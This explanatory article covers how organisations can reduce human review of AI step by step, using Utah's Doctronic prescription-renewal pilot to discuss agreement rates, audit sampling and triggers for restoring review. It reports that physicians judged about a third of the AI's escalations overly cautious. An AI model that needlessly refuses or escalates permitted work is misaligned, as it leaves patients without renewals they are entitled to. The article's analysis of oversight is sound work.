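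In both sectors, the cases left for people can be harder. The Bangladeshi specialists saw more complex patients, and some customers were already frustrated when the AI passed them to Taobao workers. A manager who assumes that a third fewer cases means a third less work may have too few staff. Keeping the old targets for cases per hour would also push staff to rush the cases that most need care.

Doctors later diagnosed many of the cancers that screening missed, and a registry recorded them, so the Swedish researchers could find them. A shop has no such registry and must rely on refused returns, complaints and low ratings. A clinic can look for patients who came to the emergency department soon after an AI reply. Neither method would find every error, but both would include cases that nobody had thought to escalate.

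## How can human review be withdrawn step by step?

An organisation whose staff check every output can hand cases over to the AI gradually, and go back if the results are poor. The usual sequence has four stages:

1. In silent running, the AI processes real cases alongside the staff, but nobody acts on its output.
2. An expert approves every output before release.
3. The AI acts first, and an expert reviews every case soon afterwards.
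4. An expert audits a random sample.

Silent running is the only stage in which staff reach their own answers without seeing the AI's. In the clinic, a nurse would answer the message about the swollen leg as usual while the AI drafted a reply she never saw. A second expert could then compare the two replies without knowing which was the AI's. Once the nurse starts approving drafts, automation bias makes her more likely to agree with them, so 95 percent agreement in the second stage is weaker evidence than the same rate in the first. The clinic still needs the second stage, because silent running can't show how staff will use the drafts or how patients will respond to them.

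Each stage should last long enough for errors to show, however quickly the cases arrive. The shop might handle 1,000 chats in a day, but a customer who was wrongly promised a refund may take two weeks to send back her coat. If the shop moves to the next stage after a day, it will have heard about almost none of its mistakes.

### Utah's prescription pilot

The best-documented attempt to withdraw review in stages is in Utah, where a chatbot made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The state agreed not to enforce its licensing rules against the pilot. According to Deseret News (2026), the service went live in December 2025, a month before the state announced it.

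A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photograph with a national record of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refer her to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries, from vitamin D to blood thinners.

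Reports disagree about how Utah plans to reduce review. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes physician review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a sample of about 10 percent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the 10 percent sample as starting in phase two. Utah's contract with Doctronic, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), gives different terms. It is titled a draft but has signatures from October 2025.

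| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10 percent of renewals each month, and escalated cases each quarter |

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, also reads the first threshold as 250 patients. The drug list has at least nine classes, so a threshold of 250 renewals per class would instead mean at least 2,250 reviews before the AI acted alone.

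Utah launched its AI prescription-refill service without silent running first. The main evidence before launch was a company study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which Doctronic's first diagnosis matched the clinician's 81 percent of the time. Diagnosing a new illness is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription still suits someone. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, says the state should have demanded data on refills before the service started.

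The agreement also lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set pass marks. Utah's second refill pilot, with a company called Legion, does. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. Setting pass marks in advance is much better, because anyone who sets them after seeing the results can choose marks the system has already met.

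### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two approved 97 percent of the renewals the AI had recommended.

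The AI escalated the remaining 28 percent of requests, and physicians judged 31 percent of those escalations overly cautious. Out of 100 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 2 |
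| AI escalated and the physician thought it should have | 19 |
| AI escalated and the physician thought it overly cautious | 9 |

The 97 percent figure overstates the system's performance. The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this step could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If two physicians each approved 90 percent of renewals at random, at least one of them would approve 99 percent.

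The 91 percent figure is fairer, but both it and 97 percent would fail Legion's first test. The other 9 percent of recommendations were not necessarily dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. It says Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements between the AI and physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower.

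Doctronic's own physicians supplied these judgements, and the company wants to expand the service. The state has begun an independent review. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot never asked about a new kidney problem, the physician might approve the renewal for the same reason the AI did, and the case would count as agreement. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is encouraging evidence about the AI's judgement, but it doesn't show whether the AI asked the right questions.

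Surprisingly, neither Fierce Healthcare's report nor TechTarget's gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, so it had probably treated fewer than 250 patients in its first five months, unless the state had extended the phase. If there were 200 requests, the 91 percent figure would be uncertain by nearly five percentage points either way.

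In July, Perrone reported that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. In mid-October, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still cited the five-month results and described reduced oversight as a future step. The agreement's 12-month term ended later that month. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 more months.

### The medical board's objections

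The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after patients could use it. On April 20, 11 of its 14 members called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and doses that no longer suit the patient. A patient who keeps refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer.

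The state refused the next day. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a licensed physician approves every renewal in phase one, and several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch. Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two can start. It also reports to the state every month, and the state can change or cancel the pilot at any time.

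This is a reasonable defence of phase one, and suspending the pilot would have stopped evidence collection at its safest stage. It is a weaker answer to the board's main point, because the later phases remove the protection of a physician's approval. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board, according to Fierce Healthcare.

Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full medical record. The national dispensing record shows which medicines a patient has collected, but not a recent pregnancy, failing kidneys or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The memo concedes that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

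The memo still recommends only encouraging patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and recording why they decline. A strict requirement would shut out many of the people the service is meant to help, since about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. That is a serious argument, but the memo also relies on physicians reviewing every renewal in phase one, which they will stop doing in phase two. It also says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet proposes requiring laboratory results for three blood thinners and a diuretic on that list.

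### What a clean record shows

Suppose physicians review 250 cases and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)²⁵⁰

The chance of a clean record falls to 5 percent when the rate of serious errors, p, is about 1.2 percent. The clean record therefore supports 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1.2 percent, but not that it is below any smaller figure. A clean record over 1,000 cases would lower the limit to about 0.3 percent. In a service that handled 100,000 renewals a year, even 0.3 percent would mean 300 serious errors a year.

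Small samples are especially likely to miss rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 is seriously wrong, there is a 78 percent chance that the first 250 contain no serious errors and a 37 percent chance that the next 1,000 contain none.

These limits are too low if reviewers miss errors. If reviewers catch only a third of serious errors, finding none in 250 cases shows only that the serious error rate is below about 3.6 percent. Several renewals for one patient also provide less evidence than the same number for different patients.

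The overall limit is even less informative about any one drug. Suppose blood thinners make up 4 percent of renewals, or ten of the first 250. If all ten are fine, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26 percent. Dinsmore's version of the agreement, with 250 renewals for each class of drug, would have largely solved this problem. Under the actual agreement, the state could move easily tested drugs to phase two and keep approving every renewal for the others.

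### Auditing a sample

Once physicians review only a sample, a fault can happen many times before anyone sees an instance of it. If auditors read a random share s of cases, the chance that they miss all k occurrences of a fault is

(1 − s)ᵏ

With a 10 percent sample, the fault must occur 29 times for a 95 percent chance that the sample includes it. With a 5 percent sample, which the Utah agreement also allows in phase three, it must occur 59 times. If an auditor recognises the fault only a third of the time, it must occur 89 times, even with a 10 percent sample, for a 95 percent chance that the auditor recognises it at least once.

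That can take a long time. If a service handles 1,000 renewals a month and a fault affects one in 500, the fault will take more than 14 months to occur 29 times. Monthly audits can also come too late for a patient, who may have finished a 30-day supply by the time anyone reads her case.

Risk-weighted sampling concentrates reviews where errors would do the most harm. Suppose the clinic's AI sends 1,000 replies a week, 100 about symptoms and 900 about routine matters, and staff can audit 100 of them. A uniform sample would include about ten replies about symptoms. If staff instead read 50 of each kind, a fault in the symptom replies would need to occur only five times to have a 95 percent chance of appearing in the audit, compared with 29 times under uniform sampling. A fault in the routine replies would need to occur 53 times, but this drawback is usually acceptable.

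The clinic must then correct for the uneven sample when it estimates the overall error rate. Suppose the auditors find four errors in the replies about symptoms and one in the routine replies. Each symptom reply they read represents two, and each routine reply represents 18, so the estimate is 4 × 2 + 1 × 18, or 26 errors in 1,000 replies. That is an error rate of 2.6 percent, compared with 5 percent among the audited replies.

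An audit should still include some randomly chosen routine cases, because the people who define the risky categories may have missed some risks. Doctronic plans to have an AI judge review every conversation. Its reviews could help physicians choose which conversations to read, but they should not determine the whole sample.

Utah's memo proposes rules for particular drugs that resemble risk weighting. Before each refill of a blood thinner, the chatbot would ask about unusual bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and would refer the patient to a physician if they answered "yes" to any question. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90. The memo also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list, and Perrone reports that the list no longer includes a drug of that kind. These rules ensure that someone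 examines the patient from time to time, which reading more chat transcripts would not do.

### When to return to full review

Before an organisation reduces human review, it should decide what would make it restore it. The Utah agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time for any reason, but it sets no result that would automatically return the system to phase one. A regulator that has publicly backed a project may find it hard to use a power that is entirely discretionary.

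A trigger based on audits has to allow for chance. Suppose the clinic accepts a 1 percent error rate, audits 100 random replies a month, and returns to full review whenever it finds four or more errors. A system that is still at 1 percent will set off the trigger in about 2 percent of months, and a system that has worsened to 5 percent will do so in about 74 percent. If two errors were enough to set off the trigger, the clinic would notice the decline sooner but would also return to full review unnecessarily in about a quarter of months.

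One very serious error should be enough to bring back human review, because waiting to count more would take too long. If the AI misses a single blood clot, all messages about leg pain should go back under review until the clinic knows why it happened. Questions about parking don't need to, because the clinic can turn off automation one group of topics at a time, as T-Tech does.

A clinic also needs staff to restore human review. If it has reassigned its reviewers, it cannot start checking 1,000 replies a week at short notice. It should keep enough trained staff to do so, or have a plan to send patients through the ordinary route while the AI is off.

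### After an update

An AI system may change after it has passed through all four stages. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians have called many escalations overly cautious. The state says it is in no hurry. The phase one results would be a poor guide to the tuned system, because the extra approvals would come from cases that the earlier version had escalated. The company also hopes to add injectable drugs, which the current results don't cover.

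Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, calls this risk "scope creep". According to TechTarget, she is concerned that a vendor can significantly change a product after an organisation has accepted it, without facing the same scrutiny again. In its proposal, which forms part of the agreement, Doctronic promises regular updates to the system's guidelines and safety settings but doesn't specify which changes would send the system back to an earlier phase. The agreement does bar renewals of drugs outside the approved list, so adding a drug to the list needs the state's written consent.

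An easy first test is to run the old and new versions on the same past cases. If the clinic replays 1,000 messages and the advice changes in 30, experts can start with those 30 instead of reading all 1,000 again. For a chatbot that interviews patients, this tests the advice but not the questions. The old transcripts contain answers to the old version's questions, and the new version might have asked something else or failed to ask about a symptom. To test that, Doctronic would need people to play patients, and then another period in which physicians approve every renewal.

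How much of the process to repeat should depend on the change. A reworded greeting might need only the replay, while a new language model or a new class of drug should require human approval of every case again. Regularly running a fixed set of test cases, as MedJUDGE recommends for AI judges, can reveal updates that a supplier did not announce.

### Agreement is not benefit

The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the medical board in June that agreement between the AI and physicians does not by itself show that the AI is safe to work alone. The College wants evaluations to count the important problems the AI misses, the medication errors it contributes to, its wrong approvals and refusals, and any unequal effects on disadvantaged groups.

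Physicians' agreement with the AI is even weaker evidence that the service helps patients. A renewal improves a patient's health only if the drug still suits her and she would otherwise have gone without it. If she would have got the same tablets by visiting her own doctor a day later, the AI saved her some trouble. But if her doctor would have found dangerously low blood pressure at that visit, the AI may have harmed her, even if every physician who read the transcript agreed with it.

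Doctronic justifies the service by arguing that people stop taking medicines partly because renewals are a nuisance. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the pilot is tracking whether patients get refills on time and keep taking their medicine, along with safety, satisfaction and cost. But three months in, the state had no robust evidence of benefit and had left most of these measures to later phases. Looking at safety first is sensible, but it means the state may remove physicians' approval before it knows whether patients benefit.

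Tracking only Doctronic's users won't answer the question because, as the memo acknowledges, nobody knows how people who choose the service differ from those who don't. They might be unusually organised, or have unusually little access to medical care. A fairer test would offer the service to a random half of the people who ask for it and compare the two groups' emergency visits, side effects and days without medicine.

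Detecting rare harms would require a large trial. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in serious bleeding from 1 to 2 percent of patients, the state would need about 2,300 people in each group, all taking blood thinners. The first two phases of the pilot cover 1,250 patients taking any of about 190 drugs. Gaps in treatment are much more common than serious bleeding, so a trial could show whether the service keeps people on their medicines long before it could rule out rare harms.
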